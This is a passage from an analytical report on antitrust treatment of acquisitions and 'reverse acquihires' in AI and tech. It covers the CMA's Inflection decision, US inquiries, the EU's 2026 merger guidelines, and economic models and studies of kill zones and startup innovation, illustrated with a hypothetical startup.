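The HSR Act requires companies to report only certain purchases of voting shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses, such as partnerships. Every deal in the table exceeded the 2025 basic size threshold of $126.4 million, but size alone does not trigger a filing. According to Goodwin, a non-exclusive licence combined with job contracts, as companies now arrange these deals, falls outside those categories. Purchases of non-voting shares are also exempt, so Google and Amazon could invest billions in Anthropic without a filing.

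It is still unclear whether a licence together with targeted hiring could count as buying a company's "assets". This would depend on the licence's terms and on any sign that the companies chose the structure to avoid review. An exclusive licence is easier to treat as a merger, because it keeps everyone else from using the technology. In 2023 the FTC sued to block such a licence between the drug company Sanofi and Maze Therapeutics, and Sanofi abandoned the deal.

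American authorities can challenge any merger that harms competition, even if the companies did not have to report it and even years after it closes. Avoiding a filing still helps the companies, because the staff can move before anyone has examined the deal. The authorities then have few useful remedies because, as Kazimirov notes, they cannot get a court order that restricts where employees work.

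#### The British decision on Inflection

British law allows the CMA to review a deal when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, rather than a legal company. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only separate ingredients. It said that employees had individually chosen to accept jobs, some had gone elsewhere, and Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology.

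The CMA found that Microsoft had got more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, and that part of Inflection's business had continued inside Microsoft. Almost the whole team had moved, bringing its shared knowledge, and the licence let them carry on with the consumer products they had been planning. The CMA considered that the team and its know-how would have been enough even without the licence.

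The deal also had to be large enough. Inflection's British sales were too low to meet the turnover test, so the CMA used a second test, under which the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product and the deal must increase that share. The CMA counted British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60% to 70% of these visits, of which Inflection contributed at most 5%. Microsoft's share was high because the CMA included visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT, reasoning that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy.

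The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, more than five months after the team had moved to Microsoft. Pi had few users and had not sustained its growth. Competitors did not see its main selling point, a more emotionally intelligent style of conversation, as a threat, and they could copy its features if customers came to value them. Potential business customers saw no advantage in Inflection's models over more established ones.

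Under this reasoning, not every hire would count as a merger. If Google hired two of Waybill's eight engineers for unrelated work, no part of Waybill's business would continue at Google. If it hired all eight, licensed their software and had them continue building a tool for freight invoices, Google might have acquired an enterprise. The deal would still have to meet one of the size tests.

Some lawyers think the line between hiring and merging is too uncertain. Ronan Scanlan, quoted in Steptoe's *Global Competition Review Quotes Ronan Scanlan on CMA's Decision*, warned that a "vast number of companies" might now have to assess whether hiring people counts as a merger. The CMA's decision gives them some guidance, but it depends heavily on the facts of one case in which almost the whole team moved.

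#### American inquiries in 2026

The FTC opened an investigation into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024 and asked Amazon about its deal with Adept, while the Justice Department looked into Google's deal with Character.AI. By mid-2026, according to Goodwin, none of the reverse acquihires had led to an American enforcement action. Goodwin thinks the agencies may struggle to win such a case under existing rules without evidence that companies deliberately evaded them.

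The FTC took a sharper tone that year. In January its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was examining whether companies should have reported certain deals or had structured them to avoid reporting them. He partly blamed the previous administration's hostility to acquisitions. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, cited research suggesting that firms can use talent deals to neutralise young competitors. In February a group of senators asked both agencies to investigate.

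In March the FTC's top antitrust official went further and said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). This was a general remark, and the agency would have to prove it about a particular deal to have the evidence of intent that Goodwin considers important.

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq is the most important test so far. Reuters' Méndez, citing The New York Times, reported on 9 September 2026 that the department had opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced in December 2025 and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. The inquiry was still open then. The department could seek a fine if it finds fault with how Nvidia handled the deal, but would probably not try to undo the deal.

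Nvidia can argue that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists and that its engineers were free to move. The Next Web points out that all of this can be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did. To treat the deal as a merger, the department would have to show that it worked like one in practice, much as the CMA did with Inflection. The case for harm would be stronger than with Inflection, because Groq had growing sales and a product that customers could use instead of Nvidia's.

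Even then, a suitable remedy would be hard to find. Kazimirov had proposed that a large firm that absorbs one AI developer should give up some of its influence over another. Under his proposal, Google, for example, would have to loosen its ties to Anthropic after the Character.AI deal. He does not think this would work for Nvidia, whose main partnerships are with its customers rather than its direct competitors. A fine could discourage similar deals, but it would not return the engineers to Groq.

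## Does the prospect of being bought bring more start-ups or fewer?

A founder who has little chance of succeeding alone may still start a company if a buyer is likely to pay well for it. But if incumbents can buy start-ups cheaply, founders and investors may not bother. Most studies find that venture capital falls in a line of business in the years after a large digital firm buys a company there. This does not by itself show that acquisitions discourage start-ups, because funding would also fall if investors had been backing companies in the hope that the firm would buy one of them. None of the studies reports results for AI companies separately.

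### What a sale has to be worth

Investors will pay for a start-up if

chance of independent success × value of success + chance of a sale × sale price > cost of entry

Suppose a start-up costs $8 million to build. It has a 10% chance of becoming an independent company worth $40 million, a 20% chance of being bought for $30 million, and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $4 million plus $6 million, or $10 million, so its founders go ahead.

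If the authorities bar all such sales, and the companies that would have sold instead close down and recover $5 million each, the expected value falls to $5 million and nobody starts the company. If sales are legal but fetch only $15 million, the expected value is $7 million, which is still too low. The sale price has to be at least $20 million for anyone to start the company.

A ban could also change the other numbers. If half of the companies that could not sell succeeded alone, the expected value would be $8.5 million and the start-up would go ahead even with no prospect of a sale. It would also go ahead if the ban covered only the largest firms and another buyer was willing to pay $22 million. The effect of acquisitions on entry therefore depends mainly on how much buyers pay and what would have happened to the companies otherwise.

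### Entering in order to be bought

Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that the prospect of being bought can even lead a company to enter a market where it would otherwise lose money, because the incumbent would rather buy it than compete with it.

A numerical version of the model has one incumbent and one possible entrant. The price is 100 minus the total amount sold. Each unit of capacity costs 10 to build, each unit of output costs another 10 to make, and a firm that stays in the market also pays a fixed cost of 601. The incumbent has built capacity for 40 units. If the entrant builds capacity for 30 and they compete, each sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 299 before the cost of capacity. The entrant spent 300 on capacity, so it loses 1 and would have done better to stay out.

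The prospect of a buyout makes entry profitable. A single owner of both firms would sell 45 units at 55 and earn 1,424, compared with a total of 598 when the two compete. If they split the gain of 826 equally, the entrant sells for 299 + 413, or 712, and makes a profit of 412. The entrant has no reason to believe a threat never to buy, because the incumbent earns more by buying once the entrant has arrived.

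Extra capacity, a traditional way to keep newcomers out, does not help the incumbent here. It makes competition less profitable for both firms, which gives the incumbent more reason to buy the newcomer out. Customers gain a little in this example, because the merged firm has spare capacity and charges 55, whereas an unthreatened monopolist would charge 60. An incumbent that expected the buyout would build only 30 units of capacity itself. Even then, a quarter of the two firms' capacity would go unused, and with other numbers that waste could outweigh customers' gain.

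Rasmusen also found that the motive weakens when there are several incumbents or several possible entrants. If anyone can enter, buying one newcomer only makes room for the next, so the incumbent won't pay much. Several incumbents would each prefer that another pay to remove the newcomer. (If they want the start-up's technology for themselves, competition between them should raise the price instead.)

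On this reasoning, few people would found companies like Waybill just to be a nuisance to an incumbent, because such companies are easy to replace. An incumbent would gain more from removing a company that trains frontier models, but building one costs so much that investors would risk a great deal on the incumbent's willingness to pay.

### How a likely sale can lower the price

In the late 2010s, venture capitalists began to complain of a "kill zone", a range of products similar to an incumbent's where start-ups had become hard to fund. This puzzled economists, because the prospect of selling a start-up to a rich incumbent should attract investors. In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) explained how it might happen on digital platforms such as social networks, which become more useful as more people join.

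In their original version, the key people are technically minded customers who try new platforms first. Learning a new platform takes effort, so these customers would rather wait if they expect the incumbent to buy it soon and add its best features to the platform they already use. Other customers then see few early adopters, doubt the newcomer's quality and stay with the incumbent too. In a 2022 revision, the designers of apps that run on the platform play the same role.

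Suppose adapting an app to a new platform costs its designer $60,000 and should then bring in $5,000 a month. If the platform is likely to stay independent for three years, adapting the app brings in $180,000 and is clearly worthwhile. If the incumbent will probably take over the platform in six months, adapting early brings in only $30,000. After the takeover, the app will work on the combined platform at no extra cost, so the designer waits.

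The newcomer then attracts fewer customers, which weakens it when it negotiates with the incumbent. In the model the sale price is, on average,

newcomer's standalone value + newcomer's share of the gain × (value of the merged platform − value of the two apart)

Say a platform with all the customers is worth $1 billion. If a newcomer wins 30% of them, it might be worth $200 million alone and leave the incumbent worth $600 million. A merger then creates $200 million of extra value, because advertisers pay more to reach everyone in one place. If the newcomer gets a fifth of that gain, it sells for $240 million. If designers hold back and it wins only 5% of customers, it might be worth $20 million and the incumbent $930 million. The gain from merging is then $50 million, and with a fifth of it the newcomer sells for $30 million. A platform that cost $100 million to build would be worth starting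 only in the first case, although the technology is equally good in both.

The founders could promise never to sell, but few people would believe they would turn down a good offer. They could also pay designers to adapt, but the incumbent can usually pay more. Customers would also no longer learn anything from the designers' choices, because the designers might have come only for the money.

The effect depends on bargaining power. Kamepalli and colleagues find that easier mergers reduce entry when the incumbent has enough bargaining power to keep most of the gain. If the newcomer can claim a large share, the prospect of a merger may encourage entry. They think incumbents usually have more bargaining power because they have cheaper capital, can threaten to copy the product and can more easily wait.

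### Do customers really wait?

Little direct evidence supports this step. Kamepalli and colleagues measured what investors did after acquisitions, and investors could have pulled back for other reasons. They did not observe customers or app designers putting off a decision. The people who wait are customers in an earlier version of the paper and app designers in a later one, which also suggests that the theory was not based on observations of a particular group waiting.

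Waiting makes sense only if the buyer keeps the product and makes it available to everyone. Bottan and Gautier found that only 31% of the start-up products that the five largest firms bought between 2015 and 2021 still existed in 2025, either under their own names or as part of one of the buyer's products. A customer who waited for the rest would usually have got nothing. But customers who expect a buyer to close a product may be just as reluctant to start using it, and that would lower the start-up's price too. This reason for hesitating fits the survival figure better, although nobody seems to have measured its effect either.

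In the 2022 version, the effect disappears if designers can adapt for free, because they lose nothing by supporting a platform that may soon vanish. Waybill could change its model supplier for about $4,200, so it has little reason to avoid a small company's model just because an incumbent may buy that company. It would have more reason to avoid a new cloud provider, because moving its software there would cost $100,000.

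Waybill's customers are unlikely to wait either. They save money in the same month that the program finds an overcharge, and a freight company does not benefit much from other freight companies using the program. Customers also cannot easily guess who will buy Waybill. The theory would apply better to an AI assistant that depends on outside developers to connect it with shops, calendars and banks. Those developers would have to decide whether the assistant was likely to last, and users would want the assistant with the most connections.

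Motta and Shelegia's *The Kill Zone* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone waiting, which is that a large platform can copy a start-up that might grow into a threat. The paper cites Facebook's purchase of Onavo, which tracked what people did online. According to the FTC, this helped Facebook spot growing apps early and copy them, refuse to work with them or buy them. An investor who expects the incumbent to copy a successful product will be wary of funding it, whether or not mergers are legal. Blocking acquisitions would do little about this problem and might make copying more common.

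### What investors did after large acquisitions

To measure the effect on funding, Kamepalli and colleagues studied all nine software companies that Google or Facebook bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2016. Google bought seven of them. The researchers used PitchBook's scores of how similar companies' descriptions are to find early-stage start-ups in the same line of business as each acquired company. They then tracked venture capital funding for these start-ups from three years before each purchase to three years after. They measured it as a share of all venture capital going into software, so that a general boom or slump would not distort the result.

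On average, that share fell by over 40% in the three years after a purchase, and the share of deals fell by over 20%. After other large software acquisitions, by contrast, the 2020 version reports that funding for similar start-ups rose by over 40%. The researchers chose large deals because the US authorities had reviewed them, so investors could infer from each approval that similar deals would probably also go through.

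With only nine deals, one or two unusual markets could account for much of the average. The estimates also vary with the method, and a separate statistical analysis in the revised paper estimates the fall in the share of deals at 50%. The number of deals was already declining before the purchases, though it fell faster afterwards.

A much larger study, *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups* by Koski, Kässi and Braesemann, covers acquisitions of every size. It uses Crunchbase, a database that sorts start-ups into more than 740 product categories, to examine purchases by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft between 2003 and 2021. It compares categories where one of the six had bought its first company with categories where none had. Because new markets tend to attract many companies and then settle down, the study matched categories in the same broad industry whose number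 of companies had been growing at a similar rate. The matching left 474 American categories, 123 of them with a purchase, and 475 European ones, 76 with a purchase.

Within five years of the first purchase, the entry rate of new companies had fallen by over 20% relative to the comparison categories in both the United States and Europe. The average American entry rate is about 4% a year, so a 20% fall would mean about 32 new companies a year instead of 40 in a category of 1,000. The American figure is uncertain because the published coefficients imply a fall of 22% in the larger matched sample but only 13% in the categories with the longest records.

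The paper reports that venture funding fell by 56% in Europe. For the United States it reports a fall of 678%, which is impossible, but its coefficients imply a fall of 85% to 90% after four or five years. Even the correct percentages need to be read with caution because of how the study handles years without funding. It uses logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so it treats a category with no funding in a given year as if it had received $1,000. A category that goes from $5 million to nothing therefore counts as a 5,000-fold fall, and small categories that investors fund only occasionally can have a very large effect on the average.

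Some of the decline also started too early for the purchases to have caused it. In the American categories with the longest records, the funding gap between the two groups (on the study's logarithmic scale) narrowed from 2.05 three years before the first purchase to 1.12 in the year of the purchase. It kept narrowing and had reversed by the fourth year after. The narrowing beforehand was much smaller in the larger sample, and the study treats the earlier trends as similar enough for a fair comparison. But large firms may tend to buy into markets whose fastest growth is ending, in which case some of the later fall would have happened anyway. The evidence on entry is better in this respect, because the gap in entry rates hardly changed before the purchase in the larger American sample.

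Koski and colleagues describe two other studies with opposite findings. Klaus Gugler and co-authors found in 2025 that purchases by the five largest firms reduced venture funding and the number of new start-ups in the markets concerned. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer found in 2022 that venture activity rose after such purchases, although the effect faded within a few quarters.

### Why the studies disagree

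Much of the disagreement is about timing. The increase Prado and Bauer found lasts for months, while the other studies follow markets for years, so both could be right. When Google buys a company, investors learn that it wants products of that kind, and some may rush to fund the next one. A few years later, Google has what it needed and the remaining start-ups have no obvious buyer. Koski and colleagues' European data show some sign of this pattern, as funding jumped in the year of the first purchase and fell back a year later.

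The studies also select different deals. Kamepalli and colleagues used only purchases of more than $500 million, which change a market more than the purchase of a ten-person team does. Koski and colleagues started from the first purchase in each category, however small, so the effect they measured includes the effects of later purchases. Their broad categories also include many companies that did not compete with the one that was sold. They counted the funding of every company in a category, so the total can fall simply because the acquired company no longer needs to raise money.

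A more serious problem is that two opposite theories predict the same fall. In the first, acquisitions discourage investors because the incumbent pays too little. In the second, which Koski and colleagues call "exit-fulfillment", investors fund several similar start-ups in the hope that a large firm will buy one, and once it does, the others are worth less.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the purchase of a similar company cuts the start-up's chance of a sale from 20% to 5%, and that in the other 15% of cases it closes and recovers $5 million. Its expected value falls from $10 million to $6.25 million, and investors stop funding such companies. But they had funded them only because a sale was possible. If the authorities had ruled out such purchases from the beginning, fewer start-ups would have been funded in the first place, so funding would not have fallen later.

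Kamepalli and colleagues tried to distinguish between the two theories by leaving out the start-ups most like the one that was sold. Those start-ups were the most likely to have been waiting for the same buyer, yet the fall in funding was, if anything, larger without them. This is useful evidence against exit-fulfilment, but start-ups that were slightly less similar may have been hoping for the same buyer too. Koski and colleagues say they cannot tell the theories apart.

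How founders respond to a particular deal is also a separate question from how they respond to the general prospect of a sale. A 2024 study by Luise Eisfeld comes closer to answering the second question. According to Koski and colleagues' summary, she found that opportunities to be acquired bring more companies into software markets, although the new companies are less varied. Together with the other studies, this suggests that the hope of a sale attracts founders, but that in some markets a large firm's purchase later drives them away.

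It is hard to say how far any of this applies to AI. Crunchbase and PitchBook include AI companies, but the purchases in the *Kill Zone* study ended in 2016 and Koski and colleagues' data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. None of these samples include reverse acquihires, which began in 2024. These deals may affect investors differently from ordinary acquisitions, because Character.AI's and Groq's investors profited while the companies lost the people who had made them competitive.

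### What stricter merger control would do

Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov have made the best-known case that easier takeovers encourage start-ups. Their 2013 study, according to Kamepalli and colleagues, supports the idea that an active market for acquisitions leads small firms to innovate and large ones to buy the results. In a 2017 study of many countries, Phillips and Zhdanov found that venture investment rose after countries made takeovers easier and fell after American states passed laws against them.

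These laws changed the rules for takeovers in general. The American laws mostly protected managers of listed companies from unwelcome bids, whereas merger control stops firms from buying their competitors. The study is good evidence that investors care about being able to sell, but it cannot show what would happen if only a few dominant firms found it harder to buy. In CSET's count, the five largest firms made 4.4% of purchases of AI companies, which suggests that most sales would continue.

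Losing even one bidder can still lower the price. In the earlier example, Google had to pay a little over $100 million for Waybill because another buyer would have paid that much. If Google could not bid and a third firm would pay up to $60 million, the other buyer could get Waybill for only a little over $60 million. A founder would have to weigh the lower price against any better chance of staying independent.

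Kamepalli and colleagues do not recommend a general ban on mergers, because in their model a merger eventually gives every customer the better technology and spares them from having to move to a new platform. They think delaying mergers is usually better than prohibiting them, because the newcomer then has time to win customers and can ask a higher price. In one numerical example, the best policy was close to free approval if the newcomer had the stronger bargaining position, and a complete ban if the incumbent had nearly all the bargaining power.

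Their preferred remedy is interoperability, which means requiring platforms to work with one another, as telephone companies must connect calls to their competitors' customers. A newcomer could then reach everyone on the incumbent's platform and would compete on quality alone. Designers would have no reason to wait, and the authorities would not need to guess how long a merger should take.

The model leaves out some of the harm that delay does to start-ups. In the model, a platform's technology stays useful for a fixed period, but a start-up has to pay its staff while it waits for approval, and its product may be out of date by the end. Long reviews also increase the appeal of reverse acquihires, which can take only weeks. In the kill-zone model, very quick deals discourage entry most.

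### The European Union's new merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines, which apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027 and replace two sets from 2004 and 2008. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions and an "innovation shield" for harmless mergers that involve research projects or innovative start-ups. The shield is meant to reassure founders and investors that they will be able to sell.

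*EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (Baeten, Batchelor and colleagues, 2026) explains how the shield would work under the draft the Commission published in April 2026. A deal would qualify if the two companies neither competed nor expected to compete, and did not work in closely related markets or areas of research. If their work did overlap, the Commission would look at whether at least three independent competitors remained and whether the companies' market shares exceeded 25% or 40%, depending on the case. A buyer above those limits that was not the largest firm in the market could still acquire a start-up with a research project.

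Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, could not use the shield. A maker of freight software that bought Waybill might be covered even if it sold a similar product, but Google would not be. The Commission would examine Google's deal in the ordinary way and could still approve it.

The draft also made it easier to object to a purchase by a dominant firm. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) notes that the Commission could treat a company with a tiny market share, or none, as an important competitor if its research might later affect the market. This is essential for judging killer acquisitions, because the target's product may not be on sale yet. The Commission could also object if a dominant firm gained data or other assets that would make its position harder to challenge, a theory called entrenchment. The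 law firm called the theory controversial, and the EU's General Court was still considering an appeal against the Commission's use of it to stop Booking from buying eTraveli.

This combination makes sense given the condition for entry. It is meant to keep sales to most buyers easy, which preserves the reward for founders, and to apply closer scrutiny to the buyers with the most bargaining power and the most to lose from a new competitor. It would work less well if only the largest firms were willing to pay enough, which is more likely for a company that trains expensive models than for one like Waybill.

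Opinions differ on whether the new rules are stricter overall. El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026) presents them as a relaxation meant to create European companies that can compete with American and Chinese ones. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, told critics that the rules were no "blank cheque" for monopolies. Cleary Gottlieb expected the draft to be neutral on balance, treating mergers that make companies more efficient more leniently and those that strengthen a dominant firm more strictly.

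The Commission has approved more than 99% of past mergers, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). If it blocked one sale in a hundred in the original example, the start-up's chance of a sale would fall from 20% to 19.8% and its expected value would fall by only $50,000. The rules could have a larger effect by discouraging companies from proposing deals, and the approval rate does not count deals that were never proposed.

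Many start-up sales will not reach the Commission, because its power to review a deal depends mostly on the companies' turnover, and a start-up can be very valuable while its turnover is still small. For a few years the Commission encouraged national authorities to refer smaller deals to it, even ones they had no power to review themselves. The EU's highest court ended that practice in a case about Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test company Grail. Gatekeepers must still tell the Commission about the digital companies they buy, but Koski and colleagues point out that this duty gives it no power to block the purchases. Germany and Austria also consider the price of a deal, so they can review the purchase of a start-up with few sales but a very high valuation.

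## Does the prospect of being bought change what start-ups build?

Start-ups seem to adapt their inventions to the firms that might buy them, but the measured effects are small and the start-ups studied predate the generative AI boom. Theoretical models differ on how founders adapt. In some, the hope of a sale leads them to build something that threatens a large firm's product. In others, it leads them to add to that product or improve on it slightly.

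### Three products and one buyer

Suppose one company dominates the market for shipping software and will earn $100 million from it over the next few years. Before starting Waybill, its founders consider three products that would cost the same to develop. The first is a rival shipping program, which would earn $40 million and cut the incumbent's profit to $50 million. The second is a program for checking hospital bills, which is unrelated to shipping and would earn $45 million. The third is an invoice checker that plugs into the incumbent's program and would earn $20 million on its own. This third product is a complement, meaning that it makes another product more useful.

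If the founders can't sell the company, they build the hospital-bill checker because it earns the most. If they can, they compare sale prices. As in the kill-zone model, the price is the start-up's standalone value plus a share of the extra profit from merging, which is half in this example. The table shows the result for each product, in millions of dollars. The last row changes only the merged company's profit.

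| Product | Start-up alone | Incumbent alone | Merged | Gain from merging | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival shipping program | 40 | 50 | 110 | 20 | 50 |
| Hospital-bill checker | 45 | 100 | 145 | 0 | 45 |
| Invoice checker | 20 | 100 | 150 | 30 | 35 |
| Invoice checker that fits the program better | 20 | 100 | 190 | 70 | 55 |

With the numbers in the first three rows, the founders build the rival program and make $5 million more than they would if they could not sell their company. The incumbent keeps $60 million after paying $50 million for the rival, compared with $100 million if the founders had gone into hospital bills, so it would be better off if the law banned the purchase. It buys anyway because an independent rival would leave it with only $50 million. Shippers may get a somewhat better program, but not the lower prices that competition would have brought, and nobody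 gets a hospital-bill checker.

The complement becomes the best choice once the merged company would earn more than $180 million. If it would earn $190 million, the founders gain $10 million compared with a world where start-ups cannot be sold, and the incumbent gains $35 million. Shippers get a program that also finds overcharges, and the only people who lose out are those who wanted their hospital bills checked.

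The founders' choice also depends on their bargaining power. If they get less than a quarter of the gain from merging, the rival program sells for under $45 million and they choose the program for hospital bills instead. Merger control has a similar effect. If the authorities would approve the purchase of a rival only 40% of the time, the rival program is worth $44 million on average, and the founders again prefer the one for hospital bills.

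A company may also buy a start-up with an unrelated product to get its staff, as in Benkert and colleagues' model of talent hoarding. Suppose the incumbent would close the hospital-bill checker, but the checker's engineers would add $57 million to the incumbent's shipping profits. That is $12 million more than their own product would have earned, so the start-up sells for $51 million, slightly more than the rival program sells for. Founders who expect this kind of sale have little reason to fit their product to a buyer's, but they need one that shows how good they are. Benkert and colleagues point out that a start-up clearly signals the ability of people who may not yet be well known. For example, Facebook bought Drop.io, a popular file-sharing service, in 2010, closed it and gave its chief executive a new role.

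### Towards the buyer's market or away from it

The table assumes that everyone knows from the start which product will be a rival. In digital markets they often don't, as *Merger Policy in Digital Industries* (Cabral, 2020) argues. A drug company, by contrast, can tell which new drugs threaten its own. Eli Lilly, which dominated the American insulin market, signed an agreement with the biotechnology company Genentech the day after Genentech finished making synthetic human insulin in 1978. Twenty years later AltaVista, then a leading search engine, turned down an offer from Google's founders to sell it their search engine for $1 million.

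An incumbent that is unsure about the threat will pay less to remove it. If it thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the founders' shipping program will become a serious rival, the expected gain from merging is $4 million instead of $20 million. The price falls to $42 million, and the founders are better off working on hospital bills. On this argument, founders of digital companies should rarely build a rival just to sell it, though they might once an incumbent has shown it is worried.

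The same uncertainty makes it hard for authorities to tell good purchases from bad ones. In *Big Tech Acquisitions*, Cabral estimates the effects of different merger rules in a model where nobody knows in advance whether a start-up will become a rival or a complement. A complete ban on mergers lowers total welfare by 35%. Welfare rises by 15% if authorities consider how large the harm would be, not only whether it is more likely than not. Suppose a deal has a 20% chance of doing $100 million of harm and an 80% chance of doing $10 million of good. A test based only on likelihood would allow it, but one that also considers size would block it, since the expected harm is $20 million and the expected benefit $8 million. The welfare estimates come from a calibrated model rather than from observed mergers, so they depend on its assumptions about how start-ups respond.

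A start-up that poses a greater threat to an incumbent does not always gain more by selling to it. Teh and Wang, in *Startup acquisitions and merger policy*, point out that the gain from merging depends on the profits of the merged company, the incumbent and the start-up. A more disruptive product lowers the incumbent's profit, which increases the gain, but it may raise the start-up's own profit by more, which reduces the gain.

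Suppose the founders could build a much stronger shipping program for an extra $38 million. It would earn $80 million and leave the incumbent with $20 million, while the merged company would still earn $110 million. If the founders can't sell their company, the stronger version is worth $42 million after the extra cost, compared with $40 million for the ordinary version. If they can sell, the stronger version brings in $85 million, or $47 million after the extra cost, compared with $50 million for the ordinary one. The chance to sell therefore leads the founders to build the less disruptive product. Teh and Wang wrote the article as part of a research collaboration with Amazon, which buys start-ups.

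In these examples the founders choose a single product. A start-up with several projects can instead shift money between them. In Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2021), *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, a start-up divides its funds between a project that would compete with the incumbent and one that wouldn't. The key assumption is that even if the rival project fails, the start-up still has a product it can sell in the incumbent's market, though not a better one. The effect of a possible acquisition therefore depends on whether the start-up gains more from a sale after the rival project succeeds than after it fails.

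Suppose spending another $1 million on the rival project raises its chance of success by five percentage points, and the start-up would earn $40 million after a success and $10 million after a failure. The extra million then brings in an average of 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million. If it would bring in $1.6 million in the other project, the start-up should spend it on that project instead. Now suppose the start-up can be sold, and it and the buyer split the gain from merging equally. If merging would add $20 million after a success and $8 million after a failure, the start-up would get $50 million or $14 million, and the extra million would bring in $1.8 million in the rival project. If merging would instead add $8 million after a success and $20 million after a failure, the extra million would bring in only $1.2 million.

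Customers may gain or lose from the shift. When a project saves its users far more than they pay for it, moving money to another project can harm them in a way the start-up has no reason to consider. A sale also removes a competitor and raises prices. Dijk and colleagues conclude that authorities should judge deals case by case rather than ban them all. In a follow-up, Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2023) let the incumbent choose its research as well. The incumbent may put more research into its own market to profit from a later purchase, which leaves less for the start-up to gain there. If the start-up also has little bargaining power, the prospect of a sale steers it away from the incumbent's market.

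#### The threat of copying

An incumbent can also influence what a start-up builds by threatening to copy its products. Motta and Shelegia consider a start-up that already sells a complement and must choose whether to develop another complement or a rival to the incumbent's main product. Their key assumption is that the start-up needs the profits from its first product to get funding for the second.

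Suppose Waybill earns $8 million from its invoice checker and needs $5 million of that to build a rival to the incumbent's shipping program, because investors will fund only part of the work. If the incumbent adds a free invoice checker to its own program, Waybill's earnings fall to $2 million and it has to abandon the rival. The copy might cost the incumbent $6 million, but it prevents a $50 million loss to the rival. If Waybill plans another add-on instead, the incumbent has good reason not to copy the invoice checker, since the add-on will make the incumbent's shipping program more valuable. Waybill can foresee this, so it builds the add-on.

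Motta and Shelegia compare this with Microsoft's response to Netscape in the 1990s. Netscape's browser was a complement to Windows, but Bill Gates feared it would become a platform that made Windows almost irrelevant. Microsoft developed Internet Explorer, and Netscape soon had to give its browser away.

In a 2021 version of their paper, Motta and Shelegia also let the incumbent buy the start-up. This makes building a rival product more attractive to the start-up, because the incumbent will pay to avoid competition and the start-up gets part of the gain as long as it has some bargaining power. The threat of copying still deters start-ups from building rival products, but in fewer cases. Copying can also lower the purchase price. While Facebook was trying to buy Instagram, Mark Zuckerberg told Instagram's chief executive that Facebook was "developing our own photos strategy". The founders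 of Houseparty, a video-chat app, rejected an offer from Facebook, which then announced a similar feature. Houseparty lost half its active users between 2017 and 2018, although copying may not have been the only reason.

### Bold ideas and small improvements

Founders also choose how far to depart from what already exists. Cabral, in *Standing on the Shoulders of Dwarfs*, distinguishes radical innovation, where a firm tries to replace the leading firm, from incremental innovation, where it competes within the existing market. His key assumption is that one firm is much larger than the others and can acquire their technology by buying them. Under certain conditions, allowing these purchases increases incremental innovation and reduces radical innovation.

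Inventors of small improvements gain a lot from selling to an incumbent because it has more customers. Suppose a new feature is worth $1 to each customer. A start-up with a million customers can earn $1 million from it, while an incumbent with 50 million can earn $50 million, so selling to the incumbent could make the feature worth many times more to its inventor. A product that replaces the incumbent's would win most of those 50 million customers anyway, so its inventor has less to gain from selling.

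Matouschek and Callander (2021), in *The Novelty of Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that the more an invention differs from existing products, the harder its results are to predict. Start-ups that must stay independent choose more novel technologies than incumbents do. If an incumbent can buy them afterwards, start-ups find innovation more profitable, but they choose less novel technologies than incumbents do because this makes them worth more to the buyer. Matouschek and Callander see this as an argument for strict merger control.

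Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024), in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, come closer to the opposite view. In their model, many research projects aim at the same goal, only one will work, and nobody knows which. The incumbent and the start-up each choose which projects to fund, so the chance of a discovery is the share of projects that at least one of the two firms funds. Banning acquisitions never raises that chance.

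Suppose there are ten possible methods for making a program read smudged invoices, each equally likely to be the only one that works. The cheapest costs $0.5 million to try, the next $1.5 million, and each further one $1 million more. The start-up will try a method if a tenth of the value of success exceeds the method's cost. If success is worth $50 million when the start-up can sell to the incumbent, it tries five methods. If success is worth $40 million when it can't, it tries four, so banning the acquisition cuts the chance of a discovery from 50% to 40%. Such a loss always occurs when the incumbent would have bought the product to shut it down, because the start-up is then the firm willing to try the most expensive methods.

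The result can be different when the incumbent would use the discovery. Suppose success is worth $60 million to the incumbent if it makes the discovery itself, $50 million to a start-up that can sell itself, and $30 million to a start-up that can't. The incumbent is willing to try six methods with or without a ban on sales. A ban makes the start-up try fewer, but the incumbent tries the rest of the six, so the chance of a discovery stays at 60%. The only effect on customers is more competition. Surprisingly, the argument for a ban can be clearer here than for killer acquisitions, because a killer acquisition pays for some of the search.

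The effect of banning acquisitions depends heavily on how the incumbent spends its research money. Letina and colleagues also analyse a simpler model in which each firm chooses only how much to spend. The chance of innovation is 11.8% with a ban. Without one, it is 14.6% if the start-up gets the whole gain from a sale and 11.6% if the incumbent does. So a ban could help slightly when start-ups are weak bargainers. This advantage disappears in the fuller model, because the extra research the incumbent does under a ban only repeats what the start-up is already trying.

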